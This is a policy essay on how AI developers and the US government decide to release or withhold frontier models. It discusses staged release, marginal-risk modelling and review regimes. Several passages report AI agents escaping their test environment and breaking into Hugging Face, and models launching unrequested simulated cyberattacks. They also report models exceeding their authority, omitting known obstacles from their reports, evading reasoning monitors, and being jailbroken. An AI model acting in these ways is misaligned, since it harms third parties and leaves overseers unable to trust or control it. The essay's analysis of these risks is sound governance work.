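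Experts interviewed for Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) were doubtful about the clearinghouse. They expected most researchers to keep reporting flaws to the software's maker first, so the clearinghouse would see only a fraction of them. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, said CERT/CC lacked the analysts for a programme of this size, but she saw real value in checking and sorting reports if the government did it well. Others thought the clearinghouse could help most by telling the operators of hospitals, power plants and other infrastructure which patches to install. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget.

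A central store of unrepaired flaws would also be extremely valuable to thieves, as EternalBlue was. The government could reduce the danger by keeping as few details as possible and deleting them once a patch is out. Companies have another reason to hesitate, because the order has the NSA's director advise on the clearinghouse and contains no promise that the NSA won't use reported flaws to attack foreign computers. They may also worry about being sued over what they share. When Gold Eagle opened, the main legal protections for sharing such information were due to expire on 30 September, according to the National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

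### Does secrecy help only while others have not found the same thing?

People who argue for disclosure often assume that secrecy helps only until others make the same discovery. That explains why GCHQ's secrecy stopped protecting anything in the 1970s, and why the Linux maintainers no longer want private reports. But a secret can still be worth keeping from some people after others have learned it.

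Several governments had built hydrogen bombs before Morland wrote his article, and each still had reason to keep the engineering details from countries that had not. Similarly, the Linux rules forbid anyone who publicly reports an AI-found flaw from posting the code that triggers it, because that would help attackers who couldn't write it themselves. The case for secrecy depends on whether the people who lack the information include some who would do serious harm, and on how much work the information would save them.

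The fact that nobody else knows about a discovery isn't enough to justify keeping it secret. Hospitals couldn't repair the flaw behind EternalBlue while the NSA kept it secret, even in the years when perhaps nobody else knew of it. Learning a secret training method wouldn't make any hospital safer, so keeping a flaw secret requires a much stronger reason than keeping a training method secret.

In the robot case, a rival is about a year behind, so keeping the training method secret would probably delay the rival by about a year at most, or less if an engineer moves there. That time could be useful if the company and the ministry spent it developing safeguards. If the robots exposed a flaw in another maker's safety switches, the company should tell that maker immediately and set a date for publication, because the rival's controller may soon expose the same flaw.

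Whether to disclose that the controller exists is the hardest of the three decisions. Announcing it would encourage the rival, but citizens can't object to a military use they have never heard of. *The Progressive*'s editors made the same complaint about nuclear secrecy. The ministry could tell the public what the robots can do and what it plans to use them for without revealing how the company trained them. The ministry shouldn't decide alone, because it would benefit from the secrecy. The Equities Review Board gives votes to departments that don't conduct espionage, and a panel for the controller could go further by including representatives of the people at risk.

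## How developers release or withhold a model

After announcing a model, a developer must still decide who may use it and who, if anyone, gets a copy. The developer usually makes this decision alone, under a policy it wrote.

### From no release to open weights

The table lists the main options, starting with the one that gives outsiders least.

| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can do afterwards | Example |
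|---|---|---|---|
| No release | The developer's own staff | Stop using it | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
| Structured access for selected users | Organisations the developer approves | Monitor them or cut them off | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| Structured access for the public | Anyone who accepts the terms | Monitor use, refuse requests, close accounts | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
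| Open weights with safeguards | Anyone with suitable computers | Publish a better version | gpt-oss, August 2025 |
| Open weights with few safeguards | Anyone with suitable computers | Publish a better version | Mixtral 8x7b, December 2023 |

In a staged release, a developer moves down the table over time or releases successively larger versions of a model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI offered its Kimi K3 model as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights only eleven days later. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run the model, so a small hospital could download it but not run it.

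Withholding a model protects outsiders only if the developer can contain it. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. The agents relied mainly on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

### GPT-2 and the use of delay

Staged release became well known through GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 could continue almost any passage of text, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It therefore first published a version about one-twelfth the size of the largest. It published bigger versions in May and August, and the largest in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

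The delay may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. In hindsight, OpenAI seems to have overestimated the danger, because developers have since published far more capable models, and the harms it feared from GPT-2 have so far been manageable. But OpenAI couldn't have known that in February 2019, and it could delay publishing the largest version but not undo it.

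OpenAI also had less control over the timing than it seemed. In August 2019 two computer science graduates of Brown University published a model of the same size, built from OpenAI's description. OpenAI had therefore delayed public access to the capability by about six months, although it kept its own weights private for almost nine.

### Marginal risk

OpenAI's delay could prevent only the harm that people couldn't already do by other means. This added harm is called the marginal risk of a release. If a forger can get equally good help from a free model, releasing another one adds little risk, however alarming its output looks. Commey credits Kapoor and colleagues with the argument that people should assess open models by their marginal risk.

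The result depends on which substitutes the assessor counts. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, contains two baselines. To decide whether a model has dangerous biological abilities, OpenAI asks how much it helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. That baseline is fixed, so the company can't excuse a new model by saying that last year's models were nearly as dangerous.

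OpenAI may relax its safeguards for a dangerous model if another developer releases a comparable model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that this policy could allow OpenAI to release a model with "critical" risk after a rival had done so, whereas the company had previously promised to release nothing above "medium".

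A moving baseline makes sense for a single release, since a safeguard protects few people if everyone can avoid it by using a rival's model. But when many developers apply a moving baseline in turn, small increases in risk can add up. If each release raises the total risk by 5%, which every developer considers too small to matter, ten releases raise it by 63% without any developer breaking its own rule. A project that measures marginal risk should therefore also track the total.

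The least cautious developer has the most influence over a moving baseline. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found no common standard for deciding which models developers may publish with open weights, so one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They propose that developers release models in tiers, with more openness only after evidence of safety. This would help most if all the leading developers used the same tiers, because otherwise one developer could still release a model that the others had withheld (the unilateralist's curse).

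### Whom does withholding delay?

Withholding a model may delay defenders more than attackers, even though it is meant to give defenders time. A foreign intelligence service can steal the weights, train an imitation or buy access through an intermediary, options that a volunteer who maintains free software probably doesn't have. Commey models this concern mathematically in a single-author preprint from July 2026, since revised. Commey chose the numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from data.

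In the model, a developer withholds an AI system that is useful for both attack and defence, and other groups try to get an adequate substitute. Each group succeeds at a constant yearly rate, λ, so its chance of having a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Commey's main example sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. The average wait is 1/λ, or about 1.05 years for the adversaries and 1.43 for the defenders.

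If the developer withholds the system, the adversaries have about a 61% chance of having a substitute after one year (1 − e^(−0.95)), and the defenders have about a 50% chance (1 − e^(−0.70)). If the developer releases the system at the start, both groups are certain to have it. Release therefore raises the probability of having the system or a substitute after one year by about 39 percentage points for the adversaries and 50 for the defenders.

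| Group | Chance of a substitute after a year without release | What release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 39 percentage points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 percentage points |
| Casual misusers with no other source | About 0% | Nearly 100 percentage points |

On these numbers, release adds more to the defenders than to the sophisticated adversaries, unless the system is more than about 28% more useful for attack than for defence. In Commey's own baseline, it is about 16% more useful for attack, so the defenders gain only slightly more.

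The strongest reason to withhold a model is in the last row of the table, which covers casual misusers. These are people who would try an attack if it were easy but wouldn't steal or build a model to do it. Each may do less damage than an intelligence service, but there may be many more of them. The case for release therefore depends on how much harm they would do, as well as on the contest between states and defenders.

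Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can reduce that harm by training the model to refuse dangerous requests. A skilled attacker can remove the refusals, but many casual misusers won't know how or won't bother. In Commey's baseline, such safeguards deter 62% of casual misuse and make defenders 13% less effective. They are worth having if the harm they prevent outweighs the defensive work and other benefits lost.

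Restricted access to models hindered the defenders in the Hugging Face attack. The company's response team tried to use commercial hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis by running GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the evidence away from outside companies. This is only one incident, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs, and nobody compared the models under controlled conditions. Commey suggests that providers could offer identified responders an emergency mode, which would solve the problem without publishing any weights.

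Commey compares four policies on total benefit and harm: permanent structured access, a period of access for defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few safeguards. Under the baseline assumptions, the defender-first policy did best and open weights with safeguards came a close second. Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards did best in 44% of them, the defender-first policy in 31%, structured access in 18% and open weights with few safeguards in 7%.

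These percentages depend on the range of assumptions Commey chose to test, so they aren't probabilities that a policy is right. Structured access wins 8% of the time with a narrower range and 32% with a wider one, where it wins almost as often as open weights with safeguards. The exercise is useful mainly for finding which facts would change the answer. Structured access does best when casual misuse would be severe and sophisticated adversaries would take a long time to find a substitute.

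### How likely is a head start to work?

A developer can give a model to selected defenders and release it to everyone later. This early access helps only if the defenders use the model to put protection in place, such as a patch, before the public release and before adversaries find a substitute for the model.

Let μ be the yearly rate at which a selected defender puts protection in place, λ the rate at which adversaries get a substitute, and τ the length of the window in years. The chance that the defender finishes in a very short interval dt around time t is μe^(−μt)dt. The chance that the adversaries still have no substitute at that time is e^(−λt). Multiplying these chances and adding up the results over the whole window gives the probability of success:

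∫₀^τ μe^(−μt) · e^(−λt) dt = μ/(μ+λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The fraction μ/(μ+λ) is the chance that the defender would finish first if there were no public release. The part in brackets is the chance that either the defender or the adversaries finish before the window closes.

Suppose defenders need six months on average, so μ is 2 per year, while λ is 0.95 per year and the window lasts half a year. The fraction is 2/2.95, or 0.68, and the part in brackets is 1 − e^(−1.475), or 0.77. Multiplying them shows that defenders finish first about 52% of the time. Adversaries get a substitute first about 25% of the time. In the remaining 23% of cases, neither has finished when the public release arrives.

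The next table shows how the chance of success changes with the length of the window.

| Assumed rates | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | No public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, λ = 0.95 | 35% | 52% | 64% | 68% |
| Faster adversaries: μ = 2, λ = 4 | 26% | 32% | 33% | 33% |
| Slower defenders: μ = 0.5, λ = 0.95 | 10% | 18% | 26% | 34% |

If the adversaries need only three months on average, extending the window from six months to a year adds almost nothing. The developer would do better to help defenders work faster, for example by paying people to check and install patches. Commey recommends tying the public release to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, instead of a date.

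A defender-first window also requires that defenders can use it to gain lasting protection. A program patched during the window stays patched after attackers get the same model. A factory that borrowed the robot company's controller for six months would get cheap labor, but it would be no safer from an army that obtained the controller later.

### What the model omits

Commey's most serious omission is that adversaries and defenders may get their substitutes from the same source. The analysis assumes that they find substitutes independently, but if another developer publishes a comparable open-weight model, both groups can download it on the same day. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that leading open-weight models did about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Its earlier internal tests had shown a lag of six to ten months. If most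 people get their substitutes from open-weight releases, withholding delays everyone by roughly the same amount, and the defenders' disadvantage mostly disappears, except for those who can't afford to run the open model or aren't allowed to.

The formula for the window also leaves out leaks from the selected defenders, patches that don't work, and differences in how quickly organisations install patches. The first two would lower the chance of success. The formula covers one typical defender, so a 52% chance doesn't mean that half of a country's hospitals would be safe. It also treats a substitute as something a group either has or lacks, although a weaker model may be good enough for some attacks.

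Under structured access, the provider could spy on its users, cut off a customer for political reasons or fail when everyone depends on it. Commey's model includes these dangers only as a single assumed cost. It also takes the cost of a catastrophe as an input, so it can't resolve disagreements about how likely one is.

No one has measured how soon particular adversaries could get a substitute for a withheld model, or how long defenders take to turn access into working protection. A developer would need to know both before relying on the claim that withholding a model gives defenders time. Developers could start collecting evidence on how long defenders take now, because they know who received early access and when.

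### Who signs off a release

A release policy has to assign responsibility for recommending, deciding and overseeing. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff test a model and report its dangerous abilities and planned safeguards to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests or find that the safeguards fall short. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

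Peters, a reporter at The Verge, wrote that OpenAI's board committee could delay a launch over safety concerns, which is more power than the word "oversees" suggests. OpenAI made the committee independent of management in September 2024, with the computer scientist Zico Kolter as chair (OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024)). But its members sit on the board of the organisation whose product they are judging.

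Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, internal teams reported on a model's abilities and safeguards, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to release it. Before a release, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect board members, and its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic rewrote much of the policy in February 2026, so details of the process may have changed.

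| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who oversees |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Internal teams, through their reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust |

In both companies, executives decide whether to release a model, and the people who oversee them are part of the same corporate structure. Outside experts may test a model or comment on the evidence, but these policies don't give them a vote.

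OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European rules. The framework requires a written justification for accepting a model's remaining risks, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This is useful because a later reviewer can check those conditions, although OpenAI still decides which risks are acceptable.

The people who do the work can change even when the formal roles don't. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Spreading the duties could bring safety staff closer to the people who build models, but it could also leave nobody whose main job is to raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

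OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before outsiders get it. The first review would cover a model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, which a review held only at release would miss. However, the post says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's determinations, so it is unclear how often the group and the board committee are involved.

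### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the model was too good at finding hidden flaws in software. It gave access to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so they could find and repair flaws first. The public got a version of the model several months later, according to KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*.

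Project Glasswing resembles Commey's defender-first window, except that Anthropic never planned to publish the weights. It could therefore add safeguards to the public version and reserve the more dangerous abilities for approved users. The window for Anthropic's selected defenders ends when attackers get a comparable model elsewhere. By September, OpenAI had a model it rated at its own highest level of hacking ability, so Anthropic's lead over other developers was probably short.

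The project has found flaws much faster than anyone has repaired them. By early November, only about 3% of the findings on its public ledger were marked as fixed. If μ were 2, about 63% of protections would be in place after six months, and even if it were 0.5, 22% would be. The ledger isn't a fair measure of μ, because it includes duplicates and recent findings and may omit some fixes. But the gap is so large that repairs are probably much slower than the 52% example assumes. Anthropic was still right to give defenders access first, but early access doesn't protect anyone until the flaws are repaired.

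### The split release of GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Under the 2025 framework, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*, the company believed its new safeguards would "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release".

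OpenAI restricted access to the model by user and by task. Organisations in Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days. The public version refuses requests for advanced work, such as writing a working attack on a software flaw. The Bulgarian newspaper Standart reported that OpenAI planned to give vetted security specialists fewer restrictions over time, so they could confirm flaws, study malicious software and develop ways to detect attacks.

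Splitting access by task is more precise than releasing or withholding the whole model. A lawyer who wants help with a contract doesn't need working attack code, so refusing to write it doesn't affect that customer. The arrangement works only if the refusals withstand attempts to get around them and OpenAI vets the specialists well, and either could fail. Neither safeguard would help if someone stole the weights.

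Controls on what users ask for also can't prevent every kind of harm. On 28 September the AI Security Institute published tests in which GPT-6 Astra carried out simulated cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. It did so significantly more often than two earlier OpenAI models, according to AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026). A vetted, honest customer could therefore still cause an attack by accident.

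The institute tested the model in simulations, so its results don't show how often the public version would attack a real system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, includes evaluations by the institute and by Apollo Research, a private testing organisation. Under this arrangement, both organisations could warn OpenAI, but OpenAI decided whether to release the model.

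### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had not met the standard for staying within the scope and authority users gave it, and had also fallen short in how it reported its work to them. Jain described a trade-off in which a model that stops whenever it lacks clear permission may also give up too easily on hard tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra was better at persisting than earlier models (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

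The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual conference for software developers, when a new flagship model would have been especially welcome. Jain did not indicate that anyone outside the company had required the decision. The company had found a fault during its own testing of a product it wanted to sell, and its executives held the product back. What to do with a shelved model's weights is a separate decision.

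### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after it shelved the earlier version. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off its own listing until the following year.

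In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety report. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity and, for the first time in a public release, High for the ability to speed up AI research.

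The finding about obstacles matters because OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly over how that model described its work to users. The company may still have held the new model to the same standard as GPT-6.1 Astra. It compared the new model with GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse than either. A false claim that a task is finished is also more likely to harm a user than a missing detail is. But outsiders can't tell whether the new model met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, because OpenAI hasn't published a standard that they could check.

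There is better evidence on whether models stay within their authority. A later post by thezvi quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which gave GPT-6.2 Astra 37.6% on the alignment part of a workplace test, about four times the previous best score. Much of the gain came from health and insurance tasks, where the model asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. Thezvi doubts that such scores mean much and considers the model poorly aligned, partly because many users complained that it misunderstood what they wanted.

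As a further restriction, OpenAI planned to offer the version of the new model with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a smaller group, which it approves separately under the name Daybreak Red. After finding that the models had become easier to trick, the company also changed which risky requests they refuse.

### Can a developer judge its own product?

The conflict-of-interest objection is that a developer gains the revenue from a release while other people suffer much of the harm. Commey expresses this as a formula in which the company weighs its profit against only the share of the harm it must bear. If a release would earn the company 100 and cause expected harm of 300, it is bad for society, but the company still gains if it bears less than a third of the harm.

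Commercial interests can lead a developer to withhold too much or release too readily. A hosted service brings in subscription revenue, keeps customers dependent on the provider and gives it data about what they do. A company that sells such a service may therefore call open weights dangerous because they would compete with it. Another company may publish weights carelessly because wide use of its model would hurt a rival. Either company can claim that it is acting out of concern for the public.

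OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against the view that developers always put revenue first. The company gave up a product, and seven weeks is a long time when competitors release models every few weeks. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former Trump administration AI official, argues that the companies should manage safety risks themselves. The case partly supports him, since OpenAI's staff found the fault before any customer did.

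However, the cost was limited because customers could still use GPT-6 Astra. The faults also threatened OpenAI's interests. Businesses don't want to pay for a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. OpenAI had also apologised that day for its handling of an incident in which its models accessed Australian government websites without permission, and another such incident would have been expensive. In Commey's terms, OpenAI would have borne a large share of the harm, so its interests aligned with the public's.

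A harder test would be a model that works well for customers but endangers people who never use it. Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview comes closer to that test, because many customers would have paid for a tool that finds software flaws, and misuse would mostly have harmed other people. But Anthropic still gained publicity and good relations with the organisations it chose. The hardest test would be a profitable model that a rival is about to match, and the record of 2026 doesn't show that either company would refuse to release one.

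Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute welcomed the shelving but told the BBC that independent, government-approved regulators should also check safety. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge called independent testing by bodies such as the AI Security Institute "critical". That institute's evaluations are voluntary, so a developer could decline to take part to avoid an unwelcome result.

The objection is stronger against a developer's decision to release a model than against its decision to withhold one. If OpenAI wrongly shelves a model, customers lose a product for a while and the company loses revenue, which gives it a reason to correct the mistake. But if it wrongly releases one, it may profit while strangers are harmed. A developer should therefore be free to shelve a dangerous model without anyone's permission. To release a model at the Critical level, it should need the agreement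 of someone who doesn't profit from the release. That person should see the test results before the launch and know in advance what standard the model has to meet.

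## When a government controls the release

A government doesn't depend on a model's sales the way its developer does, so it is an obvious candidate to check the developer's decision. The United States began checking these decisions in June 2026, first by invitation and ten days later by order.

### Advice, review, licensing and prohibition

A government can control a release in four ways. It can give advice, which the developer may ignore. It can offer a voluntary review, in which officials examine a model before release but the developer still decides whether to release it. It can require a licence, which makes release without permission illegal. Or it can prohibit the release altogether.

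| Form of control | If the developer releases anyway | US example in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice or request | No legal penalty | The request to limit GPT-5.6 |
| Voluntary review | No legal penalty | Executive Order 14409 |
| Licensing | It breaks the law unless it has a licence | The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as written |
| Prohibition | It breaks the law | The same directive, in effect, for its first two weeks |

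The first two forms are voluntary only if a developer can refuse without being punished some other way. A company will not treat a request as optional if the same government has just shut down a competitor's product.

### Executive Order 14409

The executive order of 2 June, which also created the clearinghouse for software flaws, set up a voluntary review. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop classified tests of how good a model is at hacking. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting officials including the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

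Under the text in the Federal Register, a developer that takes part can do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model under development is covered.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it.
3. Work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

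The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, and the order doesn't specify how long partners should have the model before the public gets it. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. A standard closing clause states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer couldn't sue under it if the review took 60 days instead of 30.

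Earlier drafts gave the government 90 days. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the shorter period as a compromise between officials worried about security and officials opposed to regulation. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, called the change a "game changer" because companies could do the review alongside other launch preparations without a delay. He also said the review was meant for models with a meaningful jump in hacking ability, not every new version, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026).

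The order covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen would not be reviewed unless it was also good at breaking into computers. The same applies to the robot company's controller. The Congressional Research Service adds that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

### The unpublished framework

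The details were due by 1 August. Two days later an official confirmed that the framework was final but said nothing about its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The White House planned to discuss it with companies the next day. In *The White House says its AI framework is done*, Constantin (2026) reported that the White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

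In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right called for the framework to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the large companies had seen it, while most open-source developers had not. A large company can plan its next launch around the framework, but a small one may not know whether its model is covered. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote on 13 October that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. No public version is known to have appeared since.

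### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved organisations. Both were modified versions of April's Mythos Preview. Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos Preview, but the government forced it to withdraw the June models. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) calls April's model Mythos 5, but the chronology in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) distinguishes the two Mythos models.

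The Commerce Department's letter ordering their withdrawal came at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It barred access by foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's country. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and shut everyone out because it couldn't check nationalities. A similar letter to the robot company would lock some of its engineers out of the controller they built.

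Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Officials described a method that mainly involved asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the method found a few minor, already known flaws. The company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied that standard to every developer.

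Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and the government gave it no written evidence that outsiders could compare with the company's account. Anthropic later added a filter against the method, so there may have been something worth fixing, but it might have done so just to get its models back.

The government lifted the restrictions in steps:

- *26 June.* It let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to selected companies and agencies, all of them American, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).
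- *30 June.* Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that exporting either model no longer required a licence.
- *1 July.* Fable 5 returned worldwide, and Anthropic was working with the government to offer Mythos 5 to more organisations, including foreign ones.

The more dangerous model came back first because a small group of known users is easier to vet than the public. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. According to Bove (2026) in Fortune, Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, a term that could cover much more than fixing a jailbreak.

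Anthropic cooperated with the government before launching Fable. By its own account, US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and other testers together spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. Three days after the launch, the government forced the model offline anyway. A government must be able to act on evidence that appears after a review. Drug regulators sometimes withdraw medicines they have approved, but they normally say what has changed. Developers have less reason to volunteer for another review if the last one gave them neither assurance nor an explanation.

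### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June, the day the government partly restored access to Mythos 5. Instead it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it did so at the government's request and had told the government who the partners were. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI was trying to make the model generally available as fast as it could.

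Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the choice of customers. HSF Kramer calls them approved organisations, and DW calls them vetted partners. OpenAI's statement says only that it told the government who the participants were. If officials approved customers one by one, they could veto any of them. If officials only received a list, OpenAI still made the choice, though it would probably have removed any name they objected to.

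On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. The restriction had lasted about two weeks. No known law required OpenAI to wait, and the government had not yet finished the framework for voluntary reviews. But Anthropic's public model had been offline for two weeks when OpenAI agreed to the request, so OpenAI knew what the government might do if it refused.

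### Did the United States license AI models?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration created a licensing system without calling it one. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) is more cautious and calls the executive order "voluntary in form". The think tank is right about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were subject to a licence requirement until Lutnick's letter of 30 June ended it. For GPT-5.6, the government had issued no order, but OpenAI behaved as if it needed permission.

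What has happened since August is harder to classify. It is a voluntary review if the secret framework lets developers release a model whatever the reviewers conclude, but it works like licensing if companies believe that ignoring the reviewers would bring another letter like Anthropic's. Under a proper licensing law, an applicant would at least know what to submit, how long to wait and where to appeal.

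### The case for state control

A government knows things that a developer can't find out. HSF Kramer cites an Associated Press report from June that Mythos had found flaws in classified US government systems, which no company could test on its own. Officials may also know which foreign groups are planning attacks and which hospitals or power plants are poorly defended.

A single reviewer can also reduce the unilateralist's curse, because the least cautious developer no longer sets the standard for everyone. This works only for developers the government can control. If a Chinese company publishes the weights of a similar model, an American review can delay access for American users but can't delay the release of the capability elsewhere.

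Some of the administration's critics accept that the government should have some power over releases. De Mooy (2026) grants in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that it is reasonable in principle to review models with strong hacking abilities before release. The Center for American Progress thinks another administration might legitimately have taken the same action against Mythos. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

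But the NSA both decides which models are covered and uses such models itself. Chatham House reports that Anthropic engineers are said to be helping the agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. If the NSA learned during a review that a model could find a serious flaw in Windows, it might prefer to exploit the flaw, as it did with EternalBlue. The executive order allows for limits on how the government uses a model during the review, but any such limits are in the unpublished framework. A civilian agency should therefore share the decision about which models are covered.

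### Objections to the American method

Critics have attacked the legal basis of the June directive. An executive order can't impose new duties on companies unless a statute supports it, so the government used export law. Under that law, the Commerce Department can require a licence for particular products by sending a company an "is informed" letter. HSF Kramer notes that Nvidia received such letters about chips in 2025, but that before the June directive the department had never used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier AI model.

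Supporters can reply that Congress made export law broad so that officials could deal with new dual-use technologies quickly. That is a good argument for controlling the export of weights, but a weaker one for controlling a hosted model, because the user receives answers while the weights stay on the developer's computers. The department's earlier advice to cloud companies distinguished using software remotely from exporting a copy. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued over its lost access. Anthropic negotiated instead, which may have been faster but left the legal question open for the next developer.

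De Mooy argues that a developer should be able to predict whether the government will review its model. Officials object that publishing the tests could help developers train models to pass them, or show adversaries what the United States can detect. She answers that export rules have long combined public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, with secret assessment methods. The government could similarly publish the kinds of hacking ability that lead to a review while keeping the test questions secret.

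The amount of computation used in training is the easiest threshold to publish. An earlier US rule set it at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union uses a tenth of that, 10²⁵. A developer knows the figure before training begins, but later fine-tuning can make a model much more dangerous with little extra computation. De Mooy therefore recommends using computation only to decide which models to examine more closely. That seems right, especially because the order is about hacking, not size.

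The deadline also needs a clear beginning and end. De Mooy points out that the order doesn't specify when the 30 days start, what would justify an extension or what happens when they run out. The delay matters for defenders too. The AI Security Institute estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, so a one-month review could use up between a seventh and a quarter of the time defenders have before attackers can download a comparable model.

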